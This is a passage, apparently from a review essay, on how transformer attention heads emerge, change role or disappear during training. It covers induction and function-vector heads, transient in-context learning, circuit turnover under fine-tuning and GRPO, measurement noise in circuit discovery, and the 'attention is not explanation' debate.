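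A small change to the architecture can prevent most of this growth. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) trained two models with the 410-million-parameter Pythia design on 15 billion tokens. One had a gate after each attention head that multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on the current position. If sinks let a head do almost nothing, as Barbero and colleagues argue, the gate lets it do so more directly.

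In the model without the gate, attention to the first token grew during training, mainly in the middle and later layers. By the end, it averaged 8.4% over all layers, compared with 1.3% in the gated model. The largest values in the ungated model's internal vectors also grew, from an average over layers of 8.7 to 320, while the average in the gated model never exceeded 69.4. The gated model also predicted text slightly better. In a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, attention to the first token averaged 14.7% without the gate and 1.1% with it.

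Comparing two finished models would have been enough to show that gating reduces sinks. The checkpoints also show that the gated model did not develop strong sinks and then lose them. Watching the run live would have added little, since a few dozen checkpoints can capture a change this gradual.

### How much warning a pattern gives

If an attention pattern formed well before the ability it supports, developers could use it as a warning, but the measured gaps are short. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, accuracy on repeated sequences always rose shortly after the attention score did. Part of this gap arises because accuracy counts only the top prediction, so it does not change when the right token moves from last place among 50,257 to second. The average rank of the right token improved at about the same time as the attention score.

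*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. It measured how strongly the model's learning on one copy of a repeated segment was linked to its loss on the other. The induction score of the relevant heads began to rise just before this link began to strengthen. In the parity task, the entropy of the two heads fell together with the loss.

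It can be hard to tell which of two changes came first. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* found that the number of retrieval heads rose as a measure of the size of the heads' queries fell, with a correlation of −0.75. The paper draws no conclusion about which change led, because it had only 45 checkpoints from one run and each was much like the one before. Two smooth curves can easily seem to follow one another by chance.

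Previous-token heads might give earlier warning of induction heads, which depend on them. When *What Survives the Reset* removed two previous-token heads from a model, the score of one induction head dropped from 0.70 to 0.01. But previous-token heads are common and have other uses, so their appearance does not mean that induction heads will form next.

Xu proposes a different signal, the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across many inputs. For one head in Pythia 1B, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, yet the head still showed hardly any induction at 1.07 billion. In all ten induction heads that Xu checked, the signal appeared before induction did, or at least no later. But Xu chose these heads because they did induction at the end of training. The number also rises in heads that become sinks or take on other roles, so a developer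 who saw it rise could tell that a head was starting to specialise, but not in which role.

The best forecast of when induction heads form comes from the formula based on batch and context size, which can be applied before training begins. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed times. No such formula exists for the narrower abilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied, which emerge at different times depending on the seed. Their patching experiment cannot give advance warning either, because it inserts patterns from a later checkpoint.

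A developer who mainly wants to know whether a model has acquired an ability would do better to test for it directly, for example by tracking the probability of the right answer. The attention pattern then helps show which parts of the model are responsible.

### Steps, tokens or distinct data

In ordinary pre-training, each step brings new text, so training time and the amount of data grow together. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the two in *Attention Head Specialization* by training small BERT models on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, with five seeds for each size. Every run lasted 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, so models went through the largest dataset about 43 times and the smallest 2,560 times.

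For each run, the researchers took the checkpoint that did best on new text and measured how often the best head gave its highest attention weight to a word's grammatical parent, such as a subject's verb. This score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the error on new text fell with it. Within individual runs, this attention structure appeared abruptly if the dataset was large enough. With small datasets, the models began to memorise the sequences, and training for more steps did not help.

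Patterns that form in sequence also depend on the amount of data. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* found that models trained on smaller datasets reached fewer stages. With 600 samples, the model attended to the two most important groups and almost ignored the third. Catteau and colleagues repeated this task, training a separate model on each dataset size until it stopped improving. As the datasets grew, the models began using the groups in the same order as a single model does during training.

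They also give a mathematical reason for the similarity, in a simplified model where a head has to find the one informative token in a sequence. Let m be how well the head's parameters match the feature that marks this token. At first m is tiny, and it grows exponentially:

m(τ) = m(0) × e^(Cτ)

Here τ is training time, and C measures how steeply the loss curves downwards in the direction of the feature. The time needed to reach a level ε is therefore ln(ε / m(0)) / C. If C is 1 and m starts at 0.000001, m takes 11.5 units of time to reach 0.1. Halfway through, it is still only about 0.0003, so the change looks sudden even though the growth rate is constant.

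Now suppose the dataset is fixed, with N sequences of tokens that are vectors of length D, and training includes a penalty of strength λ on large parameters. The penalty holds m at zero unless

N / D > λ / C

The same C appears in both results, so a feature that makes more difference to the loss takes less time and less data to learn. The exact correspondence holds only in a limiting case with a strong penalty. On a logarithmic scale, m would grow over time in a straight line that one could extend into the future, but measuring m requires already knowing the feature.

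The experiments with BERT cover one small architecture and one kind of head. Catteau and colleagues also point out that their threshold depends on the learning rate, because they chose the checkpoints by performance on new text. They add that some changes in a model's abilities may come purely from training dynamics.

The amount of data cannot fully explain when a pattern forms. Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia seeds were trained on the same amount of text but acquired the same ability at very different times, and some never acquired it. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, the number of tokens required changed with the batch size. It seems likely that a model needs enough suitable data for a pattern to form at all, while training settings and chance affect when it forms. The point at which a pattern forms in one run is therefore a poor guide to another run with a different batch size, dataset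 or seed, unless a formula like Aoyama and colleagues' can correct for the difference.

Finding the threshold in dataset size required one well-trained model for each size, rather than a dense series of checkpoints from any one run, so a researcher with a suitable collection of finished models could also have found it.

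## Heads that change role or disappear before training ends

Some attention heads change role during training, and some attention patterns form and then disappear. A finished model has no direct record of these changes, so they are the best candidates for findings that require checkpoints. They are also easy to misjudge, because variation in the measurement alone can make a head seem to appear and disappear.

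### From induction heads to function-vector heads

After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the task summary in a function-vector head's output might be something like "give the opposite". Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified such heads with prompts of ten examples whose answers they had shuffled, so that the examples no longer revealed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this helped:

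score = P(right answer with the average output) − P(right answer with the original output)

They calculated a function-vector score and an induction score for every head at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, and classed the top 2% on each score as function-vector heads and induction heads respectively. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000, and their scores soon levelled off. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads. These formed at the same time as the heads that remained induction heads and had similar induction scores, but those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head, and the heads that finished as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout training.

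In the finished models, few or no heads are in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, but function-vector heads typically have higher induction scores than at least 90% of all heads. An analyst could infer from this that the two kinds of head are related, but not that individual heads had changed from one to the other.

The models' ability to learn from examples began to improve at about the time that induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did. Analysing only the finished models could also be misleading, because induction heads look irrelevant to this ability by then. In finished models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the function-vector heads reduced accuracy on new tasks about as little as ablating random heads.

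Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain the change. Induction may be an early version of the function-vector mechanism, and heads may stop doing it once the better mechanism develops. Or the heads may still do induction but have taken on other functions as well, which spreads their attention over more kinds of target and lowers their induction scores. They see a problem with the second explanation, because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of damage.

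### How precise a head's parameters have to be

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed heads without using attention patterns. They measured how precise a head's parameters have to be for the model to work as well as it does.

Suppose someone varies the parameters of one head slightly, leaves the rest of the model alone, and accepts every setting that changes the loss by less than a tolerance t. Let V(t) be the volume of acceptable settings. Halving the tolerance shrinks this volume, and the coefficient is the number of times it halves, for very small t:

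λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)]

If a quarter of the volume remains, λ is 2. A head that follows a simple rule tends to have a low λ, while one that has memorised many specific combinations of tokens has a high λ. In practice, the researchers estimate λ by making many small random changes to the head's parameters and averaging the effect on the loss.

When the attention heads of small two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks were measured throughout training, their curves looked alike at first and then separated. When an algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, the groups matched a classification based on what the heads do, such as attending to the previous token or doing induction.

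Some heads also changed role. At step 8,500, several heads that ended training as previous-token or induction heads were still helping to predict common combinations of three or four tokens. One first-layer head was responsible for certain combinations then, but by the end of training, ablating it mainly affected the prediction of closing brackets. A second-layer head specialises in brackets, and patching showed that it had come to depend on first-layer heads for nested brackets.

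Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing the curves over time, but at least one of their results could be found in the finished model. At the end of training, two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. The estimates are less reliable in the middle of training, because the theory assumes that the loss has reached a local minimum. The researchers are more confident in the order of the heads than in the exact values.

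### In-context learning that fades

A model can lose a whole strategy during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial data that the models could predict either from examples in the prompt or from associations stored in their parameters. The models first learned to use the examples and later relied on stored associations. The training loss fell throughout, so it did not show that an ability was disappearing.

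*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traced the change to particular heads in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer. Each input contains two labelled handwritten characters, followed by a third for the model to label. The third is always another drawing of one of the first two, and each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can either copy the label of the matching character in the input or use the label it has memorised.

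The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to see which strategy dominated. A model that relies on the prompt then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. The models relied on the prompt early in training and on memory at the end. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences (roughly steps 94,000 to 625,000).

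The early strategy used the standard induction circuit, in which induction heads in the second layer rely on previous-token heads in the first. The first-layer heads gradually shifted their attention from the previous token to their own position. The second-layer heads hardly changed. They still attended to a label in the prompt and copied it, but they now chose the label that the model had learned to associate with the character.

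Two experiments with saved checkpoints support this account:

- The researchers gave every checkpoint the second layer of the finished model. After an initial stretch of training, the combined models behaved like the originals at every stage, including the stage when the early strategy dominated.
- They gave later checkpoints the first layer of an earlier one. The models' behaviour then stopped changing at that earlier point.

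The finished model's second layer depends on the first in a way that makes little sense without this history. When the researchers removed the first layer's influence on the second layer's keys, accuracy on a test of the memory-based strategy dropped from 98.7% to 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a transformer with only one layer can learn the same strategy. The dependence probably exists because the second layer first developed to work with previous-token heads. It resembles the human tailbone in Saphra's comparison. Someone with only the finished model would have found the dependence but not the earlier heads that probably explain it.

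There are several theories about why the early strategy fades. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), Chan, Chen and colleagues present a simplified model in which using the prompt is initially more accurate for rare classes, but memory becomes more accurate once the model has seen enough examples of each class. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) proposes a more general trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that shifts during training, so that a more accurate solution can replace a simpler one that developed earlier. The fading is not inevitable, since the early strategy persisted when Singh and colleagues used the same drawing in the prompt and the question.

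### Worse than guessing at step 2,000

Language models trained on ordinary text also go through a temporary stage that isn't visible in the finished model. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models on sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and stop just before the other. For example, "Mary" is the right continuation of "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy started near 50%, fell to 32% at step 2,000, and later rose to nearly 100%. Models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters had similar dips.

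The dip recurred in all nine retrained versions of the 160-million-parameter model that the researchers tested, which used different seeds, data orders or starting parameters. They fell below 50%, to an average of 28%. The dip was not visible in the loss on ordinary text, which fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

The explanation involves two groups of heads that develop at different times. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active at step 2,000. The head that does most to counteract them in the finished model was not. In the finished model, this head attends from the last position to the second "John" and lowers the logit for "John" as the next token. The researchers traced it back through the checkpoints:

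| Step | Attention to the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head's attention pattern had almost formed by step 3,000, but its effect on the logit was still less than a quarter of the final value. Between steps 3,000 and 5,000, the attention weakened while the effect more than tripled. Someone watching only attention heatmaps would have thought the head had finished developing at step 3,000, because heatmaps don't show the head's output.

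To test the account, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final parameters into the model from step 2,000. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69%, and the difference between the two names' logits moved 35% of the way to its final value. In the larger models, the same copying moved the difference 68% and 41% of the way.

They also selected 21 heads that seemed to favour the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name. On prompts with new names and wording, this raised the right name's logit relative to the repeated name's. Replacing the outputs of any of 200 comparison groups of heads with similar attention and output had at most about a twentieth of this effect. The contrast was much weaker in a separately trained model of the same size, where the effect of the best comparison group came very close to that of the selected heads.

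The 21 heads were harmful at step 2,000 but eventually began to help in the published 160-million-parameter model, so an analysis of the finished model would have given the wrong idea of their earlier role. This fits Baherwani and colleagues' observation that, just before a model solved such a sentence, one of its heads still attended largely to the wrong name.

The dip is real but has little effect on what the model would write. At step 2,000, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and in 98.7% of the prompts another token was more likely than either. Finding the dip required checkpoints from the right part of training. The published checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at this stage, which was just close enough to show it. The separately trained model had checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip, which put its lowest point at step 2,850.

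### Different heads, same algorithm

Tigges and colleagues' finding that the algorithm stays the same while heads change is more reassuring, and they studied the same kind of sentence and the same family of models. Besides the name-copying head described earlier, the 160-million-parameter model had a head that continued sequences, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". This head lost the behaviour towards the end of training, as another head became better at it. If only the heads change, findings from the finished model should largely apply to earlier checkpoints too.

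Their test of the algorithm had three stages. They first worked out how the finished 160-million-parameter model solves the task:

1. Induction heads detect that a name has occurred before.
2. Other heads use this to steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name.
3. The name-copying heads copy the remaining name, while suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

They then defined a score for how much the model relies on each step. For the second, for example, they ablated the steering heads but let the change affect the output only through the name-copying heads. They divided the damage by that from ablating every earlier head along the same route:

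score = damage from ablating the steering heads / damage from ablating all earlier heads

Finally, they calculated the scores at every checkpoint of this model after the mechanism had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints for larger models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

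Tigges and colleagues took only the algorithm from the finished model and chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint, which avoided choosing heads with hindsight. They counted a head if ablating it hurt performance and it scored at least 10% on a test of the relevant behaviour. The denominator of their scores also includes heads outside the known algorithm, so the scores should have dropped if the model had switched to a different method.

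With a score of 50%, another mechanism could still contribute substantially alongside the known one. The scores also begin only once every type of head in the algorithm is present, so they exclude any earlier stage in which the model did something else. The dip at step 2,000 comes after about 4.2 billion tokens, within the range of 2 to 8 billion in which the name-copying heads emerge, so the two studies mostly describe different periods. Analysing the finished model is therefore a fairly reliable way to learn about the long period after the mechanism forms, but not about how it forms.

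The character-labelling experiment had almost the opposite result. The second-layer heads stayed the same, but the strategy they were part of changed long after the first strategy had formed. That artificial task offered two good strategies, whereas the sentences about two people may offer only one. Tigges and colleagues note that harder tasks may also permit more solutions.

### Fine-tuning adds heads, reinforcement learning switches them

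Training on mathematical reasoning after pre-training is one such harder setting. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model already specialised in mathematics, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce written solutions. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training made the better ones more likely.

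Every 100 steps, the researchers extracted the model's circuit for competition mathematics, meaning the set of components that accounts for its behaviour on that task. They scored each connection between components by its estimated effect on the output, kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, and removed any of those that scored below 0.1. They counted a head as new if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

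With supervised fine-tuning, many new heads appeared, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. With GRPO, the number of new heads rose and fell roughly with the model's reward. Heads that appeared early often disappeared, and few new heads remained at the end. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that keeps only the heads that improve the reward.

Other details make this contrast less clear. The learning rate was 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for the main GRPO run, so the two methods probably changed the parameters by very different amounts. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO activated many more heads after step 500, making the result look more like supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that this model started with weaker mathematical skills. Yet its GRPO learning rate was one-fifth of the main run's, which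 makes it harder to attribute the many new heads to large changes in the model.

The prompts also differed, because the method contrasted the opening of the original model's own answer with that of a reasoning model's answer, then reversed the two for the trained models. Some heads may therefore be new because they respond to a different style of text. Running the original and trained models on the same contrast would separate the effect of training from that of the prompts.

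Ablation gives mixed support for the idea that the new heads do the reasoning. Switching off about ten of the heads that appeared in supervised fine-tuning reduced scores sharply, often close to zero. But in a related 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching off the reasoning heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, only from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one problem. Switching off heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the AIME score to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off the reasoning heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

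### General and specialised heads in OLMo

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found a lot of turnover among heads during ordinary pre-training. They tested 41 versions of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, on 160 facts in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". For each predicted token, they traced the calculation backwards and kept only the components that contributed more than a set amount.

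They then gave each head the broadest role for which it qualified. A general head contributes to more than 10% of all tokens, on average over the facts. An entity head does so for the names and answers in the sentences, a relation-specific head for the answers of one type of fact, such as capital cities, and an answer-specific head for the answer to at least one particular fact. The number of active heads almost quadrupled:

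| Role | Step 5,000 | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-specific | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

Throughout training, the general heads overlapped strongly with those of the finished model. Answer-specific heads changed the most, with an overlap (intersection over union) of only 0.2 between the finished model and the version before it in the series. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model frequently reassigns heads.

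The last two checkpoints are much further apart than the others. The series has a checkpoint every 5,000 steps up to step 200,000, and the next one is the finished model at step 651,581. The model trained on almost 1.9 trillion tokens between them, so even slow changes could have produced the low overlap.

### How a cut-off can create turnover

The low overlap could also arise without any change in what the heads do. Heads are classified by whether a continuous score passes a threshold, so a tiny difference in the parameters or the prompts can change the classification of a head that scores near the threshold.

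Suppose a group of heads never changes, but each has a probability p of passing the cut-off whenever someone measures it. A head passes both of two measurements with probability p², and at least one of them with probability 2p − p². The expected overlap is therefore about

J = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If p, the chance that a measurement selects a given head, is one third, the overlap J between two measurements is about 0.2. With 297 such heads, each measurement would select about 99, the number of answer-specific heads in the finished OLMo model. Real turnover could produce the same overlap. If the model had 99 answer-specific heads at both points, kept 33 and replaced the other 66, the overlap would be 33/165, or 0.2.

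The answer-specific category is especially exposed to this problem because one borderline decision about one fact can change a head's role. Suppose a type of fact has 14 examples with one-token answers, and a head qualifies for neither of the broader roles. If the head contributes to one of the 14 answers (7%), it is answer-specific. If it contributes to two (14%), it passes the 10% threshold and becomes relation-specific. If it contributes to none, it may count as inactive. Heads are classed as general based on an average over every token of all 160 facts, which may partly explain why general heads look more stable.

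Hakimi and colleagues checked that moderate changes to the threshold did not alter the overall trends. This supports the finding that the number of active heads grew, and random errors alone would be unlikely to produce that growth. It doesn't settle whether the turnover is real, because every threshold has its own borderline heads.

Research on circuits suggests that such errors are large. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the scoring method used by both Park and Tigges finds significantly different circuits on a new sample of the same kind of prompt. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that a simpler version of the method gave different results when only the names in the sentences about two people changed. Another method gave different results when it examined the heads of each layer in a different order.

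*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces the problem to steps that every method of this kind needs. A component's importance varies between inputs, and the researcher averages it over a limited sample, then applies a cut-off to choose what to include. The paper adds that a stable core of important components could exist within a changing outer part, which a measure that treats all connections equally would miss.

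The circuits are not arbitrary, however. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the reasonable choices an analyst has to make and measured an instability of 0.27 for circuits of a fixed size, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

The objection is stronger for some findings than for others. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, attention rises from 0.009 to 0.849 within 1,000 steps, which is too large a change to be a borderline case. The change from induction to function-vector heads is visible in the scores themselves, which moved in one direction over several checkpoints. Errors in choosing heads would also tend to make the algorithm scores of Tigges and colleagues fluctuate, so they are unlikely to explain why those scores stayed steady.

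For the reasoning models, the evidence is stronger for heads that stay in the circuit than for heads that come and go. A head with an even chance of passing the cut-off would appear in ten circuits in a row only about once in a thousand times. Borderline scores could explain the heads that switch on and off under GRPO. The apparent link with the reward is some evidence against this explanation, since random errors should not correlate with the reward.

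### Measuring the same checkpoint twice

Repeated measurements would help separate real turnover from measurement errors. The same checkpoint gives the same result on the same prompts, so the repeat has to vary something that should not matter. For answer-specific heads, that could be the wording of the sentences, with the facts kept the same because different facts may use different heads.

A researcher could then compare three overlaps: between two wordings at the same checkpoint, between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, and between checkpoints several hundred thousand steps apart. The figures below are invented to show what the main possibilities would look like:

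| What is happening | Same checkpoint, new wording | 1,000 steps apart | 450,000 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slow turnover, few errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fast turnover, few errors | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slow turnover and many errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An overlap of 0.2 between checkpoints would be no evidence of change if two wordings at the same checkpoint also had an overlap of only 0.2, but most of the difference between checkpoints would be real if the wordings had an overlap of 0.9. OLMo's developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps later in training, so researchers could make all three comparisons without training anything.

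Plotting the scores would also help. In a list of the heads that pass, a head that goes from 0.11 to 0.09 disappears just like one that goes from 0.8 to 0, but only the second has clearly changed. Another option is to use two thresholds, so that a head joins the list above 0.15, for example, and leaves it only below 0.05. Small fluctuations around 0.1 would then not change the list.

Researchers could apply the same approach to GRPO by extracting several circuits from the original model, each from a different sample of problems, and counting the heads that appear in one circuit but not another. The original model has had no GRPO training, so these differences between circuits would all come from the measurement. If the number of differing heads were close to the usual rise and fall during GRPO, there would be little reason to think that the training was switching heads on and off.

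## Testing whether a pattern was needed for learning

Suppose a finished model has a head that attends from each verb to its object. The model's output may or may not get worse when someone removes that head. And whatever the removal does now, the model may or may not have needed such a head to learn grammar in the first place. It is easy to run these claims together, but each needs its own evidence:

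| Question | Test | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pattern present? | Measure attention on a probe set | One copy of the model |
| Does the finished model depend on it? | Ablate or patch it | The finished model |
| Did the model need it in order to learn? | Block, promote or fix it during training and compare the results | New training runs |

### Grammar heads in finished models

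*What Does BERT Look At?* identified BERT's grammar heads by using each head to predict a word's grammatical partner. The prediction was the other word with the highest attention weight. The researchers ran BERT on annotated sentences from the Wall Street Journal and compared the best head for each relation with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as one place to the right.

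| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Object and preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Particle and verb ("give up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

An accuracy of 70% on nouns that modify nouns is weak evidence that a head has learned grammar, because the fixed rule does just as well. The head for direct objects is much stronger evidence. No single head does well on grammar as a whole, and Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) reached the same conclusion in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*. They add that attention weights may not reveal much of what models like BERT know about syntax.

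A strong pattern can also have little effect. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention goes to the markers that separate two texts, but gradients indicate that changing this attention would hardly change the output.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested whether finished models depend on their attention heads. They studied translation from English, mainly into Russian, using a transformer with 48 heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Some of these heads attend to a neighbouring word, some follow a grammatical relation, and one in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

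The researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and continued training the finished model with a penalty for open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. In practice, nearly all gates ended up either fully open or fully closed, so the closed heads could be removed. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, by only 0.15. Heads with a recognisable role were removed last. When very few heads remained, some that had attended to neighbouring words also began to follow grammatical relations.

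So the finished model needs its specialised heads more than the others. But the heads it can spare may still have helped it to learn. Voita and colleagues checked this by pruning heads throughout the model, including the part that writes the translation, and then training new models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer:

| Heads in the model | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
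|---|---|---|
| 144 (full model) | 29.60 | |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The models that started with all their heads and were then pruned did better at every size, by up to half a point. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the pruned models had been through the full model's training before pruning began. Still, it suggests that ablating a finished model can underestimate what the model needed during training.

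### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated in several 2019 papers whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most experiments used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The attention layer averages the vectors for all the words, and a classifier predicts the answer from that average.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) assumed that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

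The test of the premise about agreement compared attention with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and with the change in the output when that word was left out. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for leaving words out. The figure for gradients rose to about 0.65 when a network that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM.

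This is likely because an LSTM's vector at one word also contains information about the words around it, so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word at that position. The same problem exists in a transformer after the first layer. In the earlier example, a head attended to "a" because another head had moved information about Zambia there.

To test the premise about changed attention, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained models. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste" in "what a waste of time", but alternative weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. An exception was predicting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words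 strongly indicate the disease and moving attention away from them changed the answer. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), also altered attention weights without damaging performance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on agreement convincing but rejected the argument based on alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

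Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had chosen freely. To test whether the new weights were as informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.753 with the original weights and 0.503 with the new ones. On another medical task, the two sets worked equally well.

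Later work found problems with this trained alternative. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that a model forced to copy the original's mistakes will probably learn similar patterns from the data, and therefore similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the method to produce attention that differed from the original model's in two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Perhaps attention is harder to replace when the answer depends on finding one particular piece of information.

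These replies don't refute Jain and Wallace's central warning that a heatmap alone doesn't establish that a model gave an answer because it attended to certain words. Their results don't show that attention is irrelevant, however, and they acknowledge that they tested only a few kinds of attention, mostly in recurrent networks.

The warning also applies to attention patterns watched during training. A model at step 20,000 still has a set of parameters and an attention pattern, and other weights might give the same output. If attention moves to "waste" while the loss falls, a viewer learns that the two changed together, but the attention may have moved because of something the model had already learned.

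Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, found evidence of this, again in LSTMs. When they kept attention even across words throughout training, the models still learned which words go with which outputs. On film reviews, the word with the most attention in a normally trained model was among the top 5% of words ranked by these learned associations 53% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. They propose that models first learn what individual words indicate and then attend to the informative ones.

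They also made the word knowledge hard to learn. Models had to copy sequences that always contained the same 40 words in a different order, so every input word occurred equally often with every output word. Some of the 20 runs failed, but every run succeeded when each sequence used 40 of 60 possible words. Heatmaps of the failed runs would have shown that attention failed to form, but not why.

Wiegreffe and Pinter had also trained models with attention frozen at uniform weights. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on sorting news articles. This was an early test of whether attention patterns are necessary, and for the news task they evidently are not. Where performance fell, the test can't show whether the model needed the pattern to learn or needs it to give answers, because attention was also frozen in the finished model. Separating the two requires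 blocking a pattern for part of training and then allowing it.

### Suppressing grammar heads in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this for BERT's grammar heads. The team included Saphra, whose criticism of studying only finished models came up earlier. They trained BERT models from scratch, with three random seeds for each setting, and analysed up to 300,000 steps of training.

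To follow the pattern, they used an attention parse score. It measures how well attention picks out each word's grammatical parent, such as "nests" for "ugly" in "ugly nests":

1. For each word, a head's guess at the parent is the word with the highest attention weight to or from it.
2. For each type of relation, the researchers use the head that guesses best.
3. The score is the share of all words for which these heads guess the right parent.

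They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The score is the fraction of pairs in which the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

The loss dropped steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, the parse score rose abruptly and then levelled off, while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy rose sharply soon afterwards. To date the changes, the researchers looked for the step t where a curve f bends upwards most:

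[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps, and the expression is large where a flat stretch turns into a steep rise. The jumps were not artefacts of counting answers as right or wrong, because the average attention weight on the right words and the relative probability of the correct sentence jumped too.

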